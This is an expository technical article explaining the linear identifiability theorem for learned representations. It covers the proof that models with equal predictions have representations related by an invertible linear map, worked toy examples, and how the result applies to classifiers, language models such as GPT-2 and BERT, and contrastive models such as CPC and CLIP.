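# Linear identifiability of the representations learned by classifiers, language models and contrastive models

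## Learned representations and what it means to identify them

A family of neural networks is linearly identifiable if, whenever two networks in it assign the same probabilities to every output, the vectors they compute internally from their inputs can differ only by an invertible linear map. Such a map may rotate, stretch or shear the space of vectors but not bend it. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that this property holds, provided the outputs are varied enough, for a family that includes image classifiers, many language models and several contrastive models, which learn by telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. People who compare networks or interpret their internals can use the result to distinguish the features of a representation that are determined by the network's predictions from those that may vary between training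 runs.

### From input to probabilities

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which turns one vector of numbers into another. The representation of an input x is the vector f(x) that the output layer receives. It has d numbers, where d is 768 in the smallest version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. For a language model, x is a stretch of text, and the possible outputs are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next.

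The output layer holds one vector of the same length d for every token y. This vector is the unembedding g(y), and in most language models it is simply a row in a large table. To score a token, the model takes the inner product f(x)·g(y), which means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. The score is the token's logit. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

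p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

Any model of this form is an inner-product model. The function f includes every layer of the network except the last, which maps the representation linearly to logits. A classifier has the same form, with class labels in place of tokens. If the output layer adds a constant to each logit, the model can still be written in this form by appending a 1 to f(x) and that logit's constant to g(y).

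Suppose d = 2 and the vocabulary has three tokens, with g(mat) = (1, 1), g(sofa) = (1, 0) and g(roof) = (−1, 1). If the network maps "The cat slept on the" to (2, 1), the logits are 3, 2 and −1, and the softmax gives mat 72%, sofa 27% and roof 1%. If it maps "The pigeon landed on the" to (−1, 2), the logits are 1, −1 and 3, and roof gets 87%.

The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding one fixed vector c to every unembedding changes all the logits for x by the same amount, f(x)·c, which the softmax cancels. The predictions can therefore determine at most the differences between unembeddings.

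### The population optimum

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p(y | x) over inputs x and the outputs y that followed them in the data. The theory assumes that the model has reached the population optimum, meaning that it minimises this loss on the true data distribution. Real training uses a finite amount of text and stops before the loss reaches its minimum.

Under this idealisation, if the model family can express the true distribution, a model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's own (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*). This divergence is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so every population optimum reproduces the true probabilities on the inputs that occur. Any two optima are therefore distribution-equivalent,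 meaning that they give the same probabilities to all outputs.

If the model family cannot express the true distribution, two optima might have the same loss but make different predictions, so the argument needs another assumption. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, assume that for almost every input a single closest distribution exists and that the model can express it. They also require every token to have a nonzero probability of coming next. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training would lower an impossible token's logit indefinitely and no optimum would exist.

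It is unclear how far this theory applies to real networks. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* for more theory of this kind, but they count infinite data and full convergence among its unrealistic assumptions and point out that it does not address initialisation or the speed of learning.

### One set of probabilities, many sets of weights

Two networks at the population optimum share their probabilities but need not share their weights. The simplest reason is that the hidden units of a layer have no natural order. A hidden layer with the linear step after it computes a sum of the form

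Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and the bias of unit j, σ is a fixed nonlinear function and aⱼ holds the outgoing weights. Swapping units 3 and 7, together with all their weights, changes the order of the terms and leaves the sum alone. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings. For a network with several hidden layers the counts multiply, so the number of equivalent settings is at least the product of the factorials of the layer widths, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) records.

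Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue many more such symmetries in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. With the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, one can double a unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing the function. In the attention layers of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, one can multiply the "query" weights by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect with its inverse in the "key" weights. The weights therefore cannot be determined uniquely, so Roeder and colleagues ask about the functions f and g instead.

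Reordering units deep inside the network does not alter f at all. But f itself is not unique either. Take any invertible d × d matrix A, replace f(x) by A f(x), and replace each g(y) by A⁻ᵀ g(y), where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. The two matrices cancel in the inner product, and every logit stays the same. In the toy model, let A add the second coordinate to the first:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
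|---|---|---|
| f("The cat slept on the") | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| f("The pigeon landed on the") | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| g(mat) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| g(sofa) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| g(roof) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 2) |

Both networks produce the logits 3, 2, −1 for the first sentence and 1, −1, 3 for the second. But the angle between the two sentences' representations is 90 degrees in network 1 and 45 degrees in network 2. We could not tell from the predictions which network made them, no matter how many we collected.

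### Uniqueness up to a class of changes

In statistics, a model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate this with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses determine it. Suppose instead that a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads when the number is positive. The chance of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. For example, a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. The pair (μ, σ) is therefore identifiable only up to a common rescaling.

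Identifiability is usable for neural networks when it is defined up to a class of transformations. Nelson and colleagues define it for a class H of invertible maps from d-dimensional space to itself. A representation is identifiable up to H if, whenever two models with representations f and f′ both minimise the expected loss, some map h in H satisfies f(x) = h(f′(x)) for essentially every input x. Linear identifiability is the case in which H consists of the invertible linear maps. It is a property of the family of models, not of a single trained network.

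An identifiability claim is stronger when it allows a narrower class of maps between representations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) sorts the usual classes by the geometry they preserve. The table adds the loosest class, which allows any invertible map.

| Class of change | Form | What it preserves | What it can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling of coordinates | each new coordinate is a non-zero multiple of one old coordinate | the individual axes | their order, sign and units |
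| Orthogonal | f′ = Qf, with QᵀQ = I | lengths, distances and angles | which directions lie along the axes |
| Invertible linear | f′ = Af | the origin, straight lines, parallels | lengths, distances and angles |
| Affine | f′ = Af + b | straight lines, parallels, midpoints | the position of the origin as well |
| Arbitrary invertible | f′ = h(f) | whether two inputs share a representation | all of the geometry |

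Each class below the orthogonal row contains the class directly above it. The orthogonal class does not contain all of the top row, because the top row allows one coordinate to be stretched more than another, which is linear but changes distances. Reordering coordinates and flipping their signs is orthogonal.

Linear equivalence preserves some claims about a representation but not others. Suppose a researcher finds weights w such that w·f(x) is positive when a sentence is in French. In a linearly equivalent network, with representation A f(x), the weights A⁻ᵀw give the same score, so the same test works there. A claim that coordinate 17 tracks French does not carry over, because A may mix that coordinate with all the others. A claim that two sentences have similar representations because the angle between them is small does not carry over either, because A can change angles, as in the example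 of the cat and the pigeon.

Identifying a variable only up to an arbitrary invertible map, the loosest class, can still be useful. For example, a pixel's colour can be given as red, green and blue values or as hue, saturation and brightness, and a nonlinear formula converts between the two with almost no loss. *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (2023) identifies variables up to arbitrary invertible maps because it aims to find which hidden variables exist and how they connect, and any faithful encoding of each variable is enough for that. Identifying the separate components of a variable would require further assumptions.

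### Agreement between models and recovery of the truth

So far we have compared one trained network with another. If the data were generated by a few underlying variables, such as the position, colour and lighting of the objects in a photograph, we can also ask whether a network's representation contains those variables in a simple form. Researchers have often used the word "identifiable" for both, but Nelson and colleagues use "statistical identifiability" for agreement across training runs and "structural identifiability" for recovery of the variables behind the data.

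Models can agree with each other without being correct. Suppose x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and y = x². Everyone who fits a line by least squares with unlimited data gets y = x − 1/6, which is not the process that produced the data. Similarly, the representations of two language models could match up to a linear map while neither represents the causes of the text in any recognisable form. Their agreement would show that the model family and the data distribution together determine the representation, but not that the representation is correct.

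If two networks each recover the true variables up to an invertible linear map, their representations also agree up to such a map, because undoing the first network's map and applying the second's turns the first representation into the second. Recovery is the stronger property, and the theorems that prove it need additional assumptions about how the data arose. Proving agreement requires assumptions about the models, and only enough about the data to ensure that the optimal models give the same probabilities.

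### Where the idea came from

The problem is much older than deep learning. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed to explain test scores by a few hidden abilities, treats the observations as linear mixtures of Gaussian variables plus noise. Rotating uncorrelated Gaussian variables of equal variance leaves their distribution unchanged, so a rotated set of factors fits the data equally well. L. L. Thurstone devoted much of a 1935 book to choosing among the rotations. Independent component analysis (ICA) removes the ambiguity by assuming that the hidden sources are independent and not Gaussian, which leaves only their order and scale undetermined. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) traces ICA's mathematics to theorems of Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s and its popularity to Pierre Comon's 1994 work.

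Nonlinear mixing brings the ambiguity back. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) explains that a function applied to each source separately can make any source Gaussian, after which rotations are undetectable. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, resolved this ambiguity for sources whose distributions change over time. They cut a time series into windows and trained a network to classify which window each data point came from. They proved that, with unlimited data, an optimal classifier and sources that vary independently enough, the last hidden layer equals a fixed function of each source (its square, for instance) up to an invertible linear map and a constant. Ordinary linear ICA on that layer then removes the map. Roeder and colleagues also identified representations up to a linear map, but they compared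 one trained network with another instead of trying to recover the sources, so they needed no model of how the data arose.

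## The linear identifiability theorem and its proof

The example of the cat and the pigeon showed that an invertible matrix can change a network's representation without changing its predictions. In a paper published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021, Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved the converse, that when the outputs and inputs are varied enough, two representations that give the same predictions differ only by an invertible matrix. The proof needs little more than logarithms and matrix inversion.

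The proof works because a model's representation is a linear function of its log-odds, the logarithms of the ratios between the probabilities of two outputs. Two models with the same predictions have the same log-odds, so their representations are linear functions of the same numbers.

### Assumptions and conclusion

Let one model have representation f and unembeddings g, and let the other have f′ and g′. Both take the same inputs, choose among the same outputs and have representations of the same width d. The theorem then assumes:

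- Equal predictions: p(y | x) = p′(y | x) for every input x and every output y.
- Diverse outputs: the first model has a reference output y₀ and d other outputs y₁, y₂, … for which the differences g(yᵢ) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, meaning that no difference is a weighted sum of the others. This takes at least d + 1 outputs.
- Diverse inputs: there are d inputs x₁, x₂, … whose representations f(xⱼ) in the first model are linearly independent.

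Under these assumptions there exist one invertible d × d matrix A and one vector c such that

f′(x) = A f(x) for every input x, and

g′(y) = A⁻ᵀ g(y) + c for every output y.

The diversity condition requires both diverse outputs and diverse inputs. Because any d linearly independent vectors span a d-dimensional space, the condition means that both the differences between unembeddings and the representations span the whole space.

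In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) assembled a version close to this one from several earlier papers. The version here places the diversity condition on only one of the two models. Roeder and colleagues require the differences between unembeddings to be independent in both models, which makes their proof shorter.

The assumptions place no other constraints on f and g, which can have any architecture and can share parameters, as in a language model that uses the same embedding table for input tokens and for scoring output tokens.

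### From probabilities to log-odds

Fix an input x. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log p(y | x) = f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum in the denominator. The logarithm always exists because a softmax never outputs exactly zero. Since the second model gives the same probability,

f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x) = f′(x)·g′(y) − log Z′(x).

The sums Z(x) and Z′(x) may well differ, so this does not yet show that the logits agree. But neither sum depends on y. Writing the same equation for the reference output y₀ and subtracting it removes both of them:

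f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

Each side is the log-odds of y against y₀. In the toy model of the cat, "mat" had a logit of 3 and "roof" a logit of −1, so the log-odds of "mat" against "roof" were 4, and "mat" was e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely. Any other model with the same predictions must produce the same log-odds of 4 from its own vectors.

This step uses the assumption of equal predictions and the inner-product form of the models. Without the inner product, the log-odds would still be equal, but they would not be linear in f(x), and the rest of the proof would fail.

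### Solving for the representation

Write the equation once for each of the outputs y₁, y₂, … in the diversity condition. This gives d equations for the d coordinates of f(x). Let L be the d × d matrix whose columns are the differences g(yᵢ) − g(y₀), let L′ be the corresponding matrix for the second model, and let ℓ(x) be the list of the d log-odds. The equations become

Lᵀ f(x) = ℓ(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x).

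The columns of L are independent because the outputs are diverse, so L is invertible and f(x) = L⁻ᵀ ℓ(x). Anyone who knows the unembeddings can therefore recover the network's final vector from its predicted probabilities by a single matrix multiplication.

If L′ is invertible too, we can solve for the second representation in the same way:

f′(x) = L′⁻ᵀ Lᵀ f(x) = A f(x), where A = L′⁻ᵀ Lᵀ.

The matrix A is a product of two invertible matrices, so it is invertible, with inverse L⁻ᵀ L′ᵀ. It depends only on the unembeddings, not on x, so the same matrix works for every input. This completes Roeder and colleagues' proof for f, which assumes that L and L′ are both invertible.

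Diverse inputs make it unnecessary to assume anything about L′. Take the d inputs x₁, x₂, … from the diversity condition and make a d × d table Λ, in which row i and column j hold the log-odds of yᵢ against y₀ for the input xⱼ. Let N be the matrix with columns f(xⱼ), and N′ the matrix with columns f′(xⱼ). Then

Λ = Lᵀ N = L′ᵀ N′.

L and N are invertible, so Λ is invertible. A product of square matrices is invertible only if every factor is, so L′ and N′ are also invertible. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion by comparing the ranks of the matrices.

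This argument would fail if the first model's representations did not span the space. The second model could then store unrelated information in a direction that has zero weight in every unembedding. Its predictions would stay the same, but no linear map could reconstruct the extra information from f(x).

The table Λ contains only predicted log-odds. A model of width d satisfies the diversity condition exactly when some such table is invertible, so the condition depends only on the model's predictions and its width. Therefore, if two distribution-equivalent models have the same width, either both satisfy the condition or neither does.

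The matrix A is also unique. Two matrices that give the same result on d independent vectors are equal, so the representations of d diverse inputs determine A as N′N⁻¹. So L′⁻ᵀLᵀ is the same for every valid choice of reference output and comparison outputs, which Nielsen and colleagues also prove in their 2026 paper. For two models with the width of the smallest GPT-2, where d is 768, a suitable set of 769 tokens would be enough to compute A. Any other suitable set from the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would have to give the same matrix.

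Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) point out in *All or None* that several proofs in nonlinear ICA begin with the same subtraction of a reference case. Roeder and colleagues consider a 2018 theorem by Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner the closest earlier result. It shows that the hidden sources behind the data can be recovered up to an affine map, but it requires the mixing of the sources to be invertible and applies to a binary classifier trained contrastively. Roeder and colleagues' proof is simpler because it has no hidden sources to recover.

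### The rule for unembeddings

To find how the unembeddings change, substitute f′(x) = A f(x) into the equation for the log-odds and move A to the other side of the inner product:

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f(x)·Aᵀ(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

This holds for each of the d independent representations f(xⱼ). If two vectors have the same inner product with each of d independent vectors, they are equal. Therefore

g′(y) − g′(y₀) = A⁻ᵀ (g(y) − g(y₀)).

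This equation covers every output y, including those that played no part in building L. Moving g′(y₀) to the right-hand side turns it into

g′(y) = A⁻ᵀ g(y) + c, where c = g′(y₀) − A⁻ᵀ g(y₀).

The inverse transpose compensates for A's effect on the representations. If A doubles the first coordinate of every representation, A⁻ᵀ halves the first coordinate of every unembedding. If A is a rotation, its inverse transpose is the same rotation, so the representations and unembeddings rotate together. For most other matrices, A and A⁻ᵀ distort the two sets of vectors differently.

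The vector c is needed because adding the same vector to every unembedding doesn't change the softmax output. Roeder and colleagues' appendix omits c and states the rule as g′(y) = B g(y) for an invertible matrix B, which is slightly too strong. Suppose one output has the zero vector as its unembedding, and a second model keeps f but adds the same non-zero vector c to every unembedding. Both models make the same predictions, but no matrix maps the zero vector to c. The proof in the appendix adds a coordinate equal to 1 to each unembedding, and loses the constant when it later removes that coordinate. The result for f does not depend on this step.

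Nielsen and colleagues keep the constant c in their 2025 proof. In their 2026 paper, they remove the ambiguity by adopting the convention of shifting each model's unembeddings to average zero, so c must be zero.

The 2026 paper also states the converse, that any A and c of this form leave the predictions unchanged, because A and A⁻ᵀ cancel in the inner product and the softmax cancels the effect of c. So the theorem's "invertible linear map" can't be narrowed to, say, "rotation", as long as the model family contains all the transformed models. A family that forces every representation to have length 1, for example, would rule out most choices of A.

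### An example with three outputs

This example has d = 2, two inputs and three outputs. Model 1 has the simplest vectors that satisfy the diversity condition. Model 2 comes from Model 1 through the matrix A with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The inverse transpose of A has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1).

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of x₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Representation of x₂ | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
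| Unembedding of y₀ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Unembedding of y₁ | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Unembedding of y₂ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Logits for x₁ | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Logits for x₂ | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Cosine between x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 0.71 |
| Cosine between y₁ and y₂ | 0 | −0.71 |

All six logits are the same in both models. Given x₁, both models assign a probability of 58% to y₁ and 21% to each of the other outputs. Given x₂, both assign a probability of 58% to y₂.

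The cosine of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Researchers often use it to measure similarity, but here it changes from 0 to 0.71 for the inputs and from 0 to −0.71 for the outputs while the predictions stay the same.

The method of the proof recovers A from the unembeddings alone. With y₀ as the reference, L has columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it is the identity matrix. L′ has columns (1, −1) and (0, 1), so L′ᵀ has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). Its inverse is A, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1).

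If we take y₁ as the reference instead, L has columns (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), and L′ has columns (−1, 1) and (−1, 2). The product L′⁻ᵀ Lᵀ still has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1).

A third input shows that once Model 2's unembeddings are fixed, only one representation of that input can match Model 1's predictions. Suppose Model 1 represents x₃ as (2, −1), which gives logits of 0, 2 and −1. If Model 2 represents x₃ as (a, b), its logits are 0, a − b and b. Matching the predictions requires b = −1 and a − b = 2, so a = 1. Model 2 must therefore represent x₃ as (1, −1), which equals A times (2, −1).

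### Models with an output bias

Some networks add a constant b(y), called a bias, to the logit of each output. Write h(x) for the vector that enters the output layer and w(y) for the weights of output y, so that the logit is h(x)·w(y) + b(y). Subtracting the equation for y₀ now leaves differences of biases as well. If β and β′ list these differences for the two models, and L and L′ hold the differences of the weights, then

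Lᵀ h(x) + β = L′ᵀ h′(x) + β′.

When L and L′ are invertible, solving for h′(x) gives

h′(x) = A h(x) + t, where A = L′⁻ᵀ Lᵀ and t = L′⁻ᵀ (β − β′).

The predictions therefore determine h only up to an affine map. Shifting all of the second model's representations by t leaves its predictions unchanged if t·w′(y) is subtracted from the bias of each output y.

A shift can change cosines a lot. In Model 1 above, adding (5, 5) to both representations gives (6, 5) and (5, 6). If the biases of y₀, y₁ and y₂ are also set to 0, −5 and −5, the logits do not change, but the cosine between the two representations rises from 0 to 0.98. The difference between the representations does not change, because the shift cancels. Subtracting each model's average representation from its representations removes t, so that only the matrix A relates the two models.

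Roeder and colleagues instead absorb the bias into the inner product using the appended 1 described earlier. Marconato and colleagues write out this construction for the language model GPT-J. The theorem then gives a matrix with one more row and column. Since the appended coordinate is 1 for every input in both models, the larger matrix must keep it equal to 1, and its action on the other coordinates is the affine map above.

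The construction is convenient, but it needs d + 2 outputs, where d is the width of h, while the direct calculation needs only d + 1. It also does not fit every version of the diversity condition. In their 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues require the differences f(xⱼ) − f(x₀) from a reference input to be independent. The appended 1 cancels in each difference, so these differences can never span the enlarged space. Their 2026 paper requires only that the representations themselves span it, which a model with a bias can satisfy.

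### Where the theorem applies

The theorem covers only the final representation. In a transformer that normalises its last vector just before scoring the tokens, f(x) is the normalised vector, because the logits are linear only in that vector. Roeder and colleagues say that the last hidden layer of GPT-2 is identifiable but that the earlier layers may not be.

The theorem does not cover a network's inner layers, which people who interpret language models often study. A network can be split into an early part that computes v(x) and a late part that turns v(x) into f(x). A second network could compute k(v(x)) instead, where k is any invertible function, and have its late part undo k before continuing. Both networks would have the same f and make the same predictions, although k might bend the space in ways that no matrix can reproduce. A particular architecture may be unable to implement most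 such distortions, but showing that would take an argument about the architecture, which the theorem does not contain.

The two models must have the same outputs and the same width, although Marconato and colleagues extend the result to models of different widths. They also suggest that a similar result may hold for the shared tokens of two language models with different vocabularies. The proof for f partly supports this, because it uses only the log-odds among d + 1 outputs. If two models of equal width share enough tokens with diverse unembeddings, and assign those tokens the same relative probabilities, their representations are linearly related whatever their other tokens are. But the relative probabilities may differ. In a vocabulary without the token "catalogue", for example, the token "cat" might also have to begin that word, which would raise the probability of "cat".

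Roeder and colleagues state their theorem for a more general model, in which each input has its own set of candidate outputs and the softmax is taken over that set. They require d suitable pairs of outputs for any given input. But to obtain a single matrix A, we need the same pairs to be available for all inputs. Suppose the English inputs always came with English candidates and the French inputs with French ones. Then we could apply one matrix to the English representations and a different one to the French representations, adjust each group of unembeddings to match, and leave every prediction unchanged. No single matrix would relate the new model to the original. This problem does not arise for an ordinary classifier or language model, because its candidates are the same for every input.

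The conclusion also holds only for inputs on which the models agree. If two language models make equal predictions for English text but not for computer code, the theorem relates their representations of the English text but not those of the code. If they agree on both, the same matrix A relates their representations of both, since A depends only on the unembeddings.

The theorem assumes that two models make equal predictions. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) observe that independently trained models almost never do so exactly, even when they learn from the same data. The proof gives no bound on the error when predictions differ. If the columns of L′ are nearly linearly dependent, inverting L′ᵀ can turn a small difference in log-odds into a large difference between representations. Roeder and colleagues suggest choosing other outputs until the matrices are better conditioned, and they leave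 a fuller analysis to later work.

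## Which classifiers, language models and contrastive models the theorem covers

To apply the theorem to a system, we find an input x and an output y whose score is an inner product f(x)·g(y), then work out what score training leads to. Roeder and colleagues found such an x and y for classifiers, for the language models GPT-2 and BERT, and for several contrastive models. The table covers the main families. Its last column leaves out terms that depend only on x, because the softmax cancels them.

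| Family | Input x | Output y | f(x) | g(y) | Candidate outputs | Score at the population optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | an image | a class label | last hidden layer | the label's output weights | all labels | log-probability of y given x |
| Autoregressive language model | the text so far | the next token | final normalised vector | the token's row in the output table | the whole vocabulary | log-probability of y given x |
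| Masked language model | a text with gaps, and the position of one gap | the missing token | final vector at that position | the token's row in the output table | the whole vocabulary | log-probability of y given x |
| Contrastive predictive coding | a signal up to now | a later piece of the signal | summary of the past | encoding of the piece, times a matrix | the true piece and sampled others | PMI of x and y |
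| CLIP | an image | a caption | image vector divided by the temperature | caption vector | the captions in the batch | PMI of x and y |

### Models that score every output

Language models fit the theory better than most image classifiers. Several tokens can usually follow a text, so the true probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. An image dataset typically gives each picture one label with probability 1, so a classifier has no population optimum unless something, such as a penalty on large weights, keeps the logits from growing without limit.

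The theorem applies to BERT, a masked language model that predicts each missing token separately, because it requires only the distribution for one gap at a time. Suppose the text is "She flew to ␣ ␣" and the answer is "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. At the optimum, BERT gives "New" and "Los" 50% each in the first gap and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each in the second, but these separate predictions cannot capture that "New" goes with "York". BERT also passes its last transformer vector through a small nonlinear layer before scoring tokens. The theorem covers the output of that layer, but people usually use the vector before it as BERT's representation.

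### Sampled candidates in place of a full list

No model can score every possible image or sentence, so contrastive models score a short list of sampled candidates. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) applied this idea to sequences such as recorded speech. One network encodes each short piece of the signal as a vector z, and another summarises the signal so far as a vector u. The score of a piece k steps ahead is z·(Wₖu), where Wₖ is a trained matrix. In the paper's speech model, z has 512 numbers and u has 256, so the natural choice is f(x) = u and g(y) = Wₖᵀz, which both have 256 numbers. The predictions for a single k can therefore determine at most 256 directions of z.

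During training, the model receives N pieces in random order. One came k steps later, and the other N − 1, called negatives, come from elsewhere in the data. The InfoNCE loss is the cross-entropy of picking the piece that came k steps later. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) derives the optimum of this loss in full.

If candidate yⱼ is the real one, it came from p(y | x), while every other candidate came from the overall distribution p(y). The probability of drawing the list is then p(yⱼ | x) times the product of p(yₖ) over the other candidates. Each position is equally likely to hold the real piece, so Bayes' rule gives

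P(yⱼ is real) = r(x, yⱼ) / Σ r(x, yₖ), where r(x, y) = p(y | x) / p(y) and the sum runs over the list.

The model's own answer is a softmax over the same list, with scores s(x, y) = f(x)·g(y). The loss is lowest when the two agree for essentially every list. Dividing the probabilities of two candidates removes the sums:

exp(s(x, y) − s(x, y′)) = r(x, y) / r(x, y′).

So s(x, y) − log r(x, y) is the same for every y, and

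f(x)·g(y) = log r(x, y) + c(x) = PMI(x, y) + c(x).

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how much more often x and y occur together than they would by chance.

Suppose two captions each accompany 10% of photographs like x, but "dog on a beach" accompanies 0.1% of all photographs and "a lovely day" accompanies 1%. A softmax over all captions would give them equal scores. Under InfoNCE, the ratios p(y|x)/p(y) are 100 and 10, so the PMIs are 4.6 and 2.3, and in a list of just these two captions the first gets a probability of 91%. The common caption scores lower because it appears more often as a negative. The two kinds of score differ by log p(y), which depends only on the output and so acts as an output bias.

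The result does not depend on the number of negatives. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (2018) proves that a loss of this kind gives consistent estimates with even one negative per example. It also proves that adding negatives brings the statistical efficiency closer to that of maximum likelihood, without changing the optimum.

The unknown term c(x) doesn't affect the theorem, because subtracting the score of a reference output removes it. It is a problem for anyone who wants to recover the ratio r itself from the score. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) modifies the loss so that the trained score gives the ratio exactly.

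The choice of negatives matters more than their number. If they come from the whole dataset, any output can appear as a candidate for any input, and the same matrix A must apply to all inputs. Van den Oord and colleagues also tried taking negatives only from the same speaker. A linear classifier trained on the resulting representation recognised speech sounds slightly better, with 65.5% accuracy against 64.6%. But training then never compares pieces from different speakers, so each speaker could have a different matrix, as with the separate English and French candidates.

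*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which learns from 400 million pairs of images and captions. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, the model must pick the right caption y for every image x and the right image for every caption. The first task makes the optimal score PMI(x, y) + c(x), and the second makes it PMI(x, y) + d(y). Both can hold only if c(x) = d(y) for essentially all pairs, so the extra term is a constant. If two CLIP models reach this optimum on the same data, their scores differ at most by a constant.

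Other contrastive models classify one pair at a time, applying a sigmoid to the score to get the probability that the pair is genuine. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) shows that PMI, up to a constant, also minimises this binary loss, and Gupta and colleagues extend their result to SigLIP, a version of CLIP that uses this loss. Roeder and colleagues exclude the word-embedding model word2vec from their family because it applies an extra nonlinearity to the score. This exclusion seems unnecessary when the nonlinearity is a sigmoid, because a sigmoid is invertible. Equal probabilities therefore still imply equal inner products, and the rest of the proof still holds.

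Real CLIP models cannot reach the PMI optimum exactly. Gupta and colleagues point out that the models' scores are bounded and their width limits the patterns of scores they can produce, whereas PMI has neither limit. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes representing each input by a weighted set of vectors. Two optimal models are then guaranteed to agree only if PMI has a single best approximation.

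### Vectors of fixed length

CLIP scales every image vector and caption vector to length 1 and divides the inner product of each image-caption pair by a learned temperature τ. Fixing the length at 1 considerably narrows the theorem's conclusion.

Suppose that f′(x) = A f(x) and that both models' representations have length 1. Then the squared lengths of A f(x) and f(x) are equal, which means

f(x)ᵀ (AᵀA − I) f(x) = 0 for every x.

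The matrix AᵀA − I is symmetric, so it has d(d + 1)/2 independent unknown entries, and each input gives one linear equation for them. If the representations are varied enough, the only solution is the zero matrix, so AᵀA = I and A is a rotation or a reflection. Gupta and colleagues prove this for CLIP-type models. If the representations have fixed length R in the first model and R′ in the second, A is a rotation or reflection multiplied by R′/R.

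This requires more varied inputs than the diversity condition does. In two dimensions, the matrix that sends (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.8) keeps both lengths at 1 but changes the angle between the vectors. A third representation, (0.6, 0.8), rules out this matrix, which would send it to (1.08, 0.64), a vector of length about 1.26. For d = 512, at least 131,328 inputs are needed.

The temperature might seem to leave the scale free, but the predictions determine it too. Count 1/τ as part of f, so that the representations have length 1/τ in one model and 1/τ′ in the other. Then A = (τ/τ′)Q, where Q is a rotation or reflection, and the rule for unembeddings becomes

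g′(y) = (τ′/τ) Q g(y) + c.

Both g(y) and g′(y) have length 1, so c·Qg(y) must be the same for every caption. The differences between caption vectors span the space, so c = 0 and therefore τ′ = τ. The same Q then maps one model's image and caption vectors to the other's. Gupta and colleagues' theorem also gives the same Q for images and captions, but it assumes that the two models' inner products match exactly on a set of reference images and captions. The argument here subtracts the score of a reference caption, so it also allows for the unknown constant in the optimum.

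### Normalisation in language models

Virtually all widely used language models normalise their final vector, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025). The common method RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which puts it on a sphere of radius √d. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, the gain, which stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. The vector f(x) that enters the output layer therefore has no fixed length.

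But the gain can be counted as part of the output layer instead. Let n(x) be the vector before the gain and Γ the diagonal matrix of gains, so f(x) = Γn(x). Then

f(x)·g(y) = n(x)·Γg(y),

and the theorem applies to n(x), which does have a fixed length. If two such models have nonzero gains, equal predictions and sufficiently varied representations, n′(x) = Qn(x) for a rotation or reflection Q. After the gain, the relation is f′(x) = Γ′QΓ⁻¹f(x), which can change angles. So the predictions determine the cosine between two texts' vectors just before the gain, but in general not just after it. In practice RMSNorm adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the lengths very slightly unequal.

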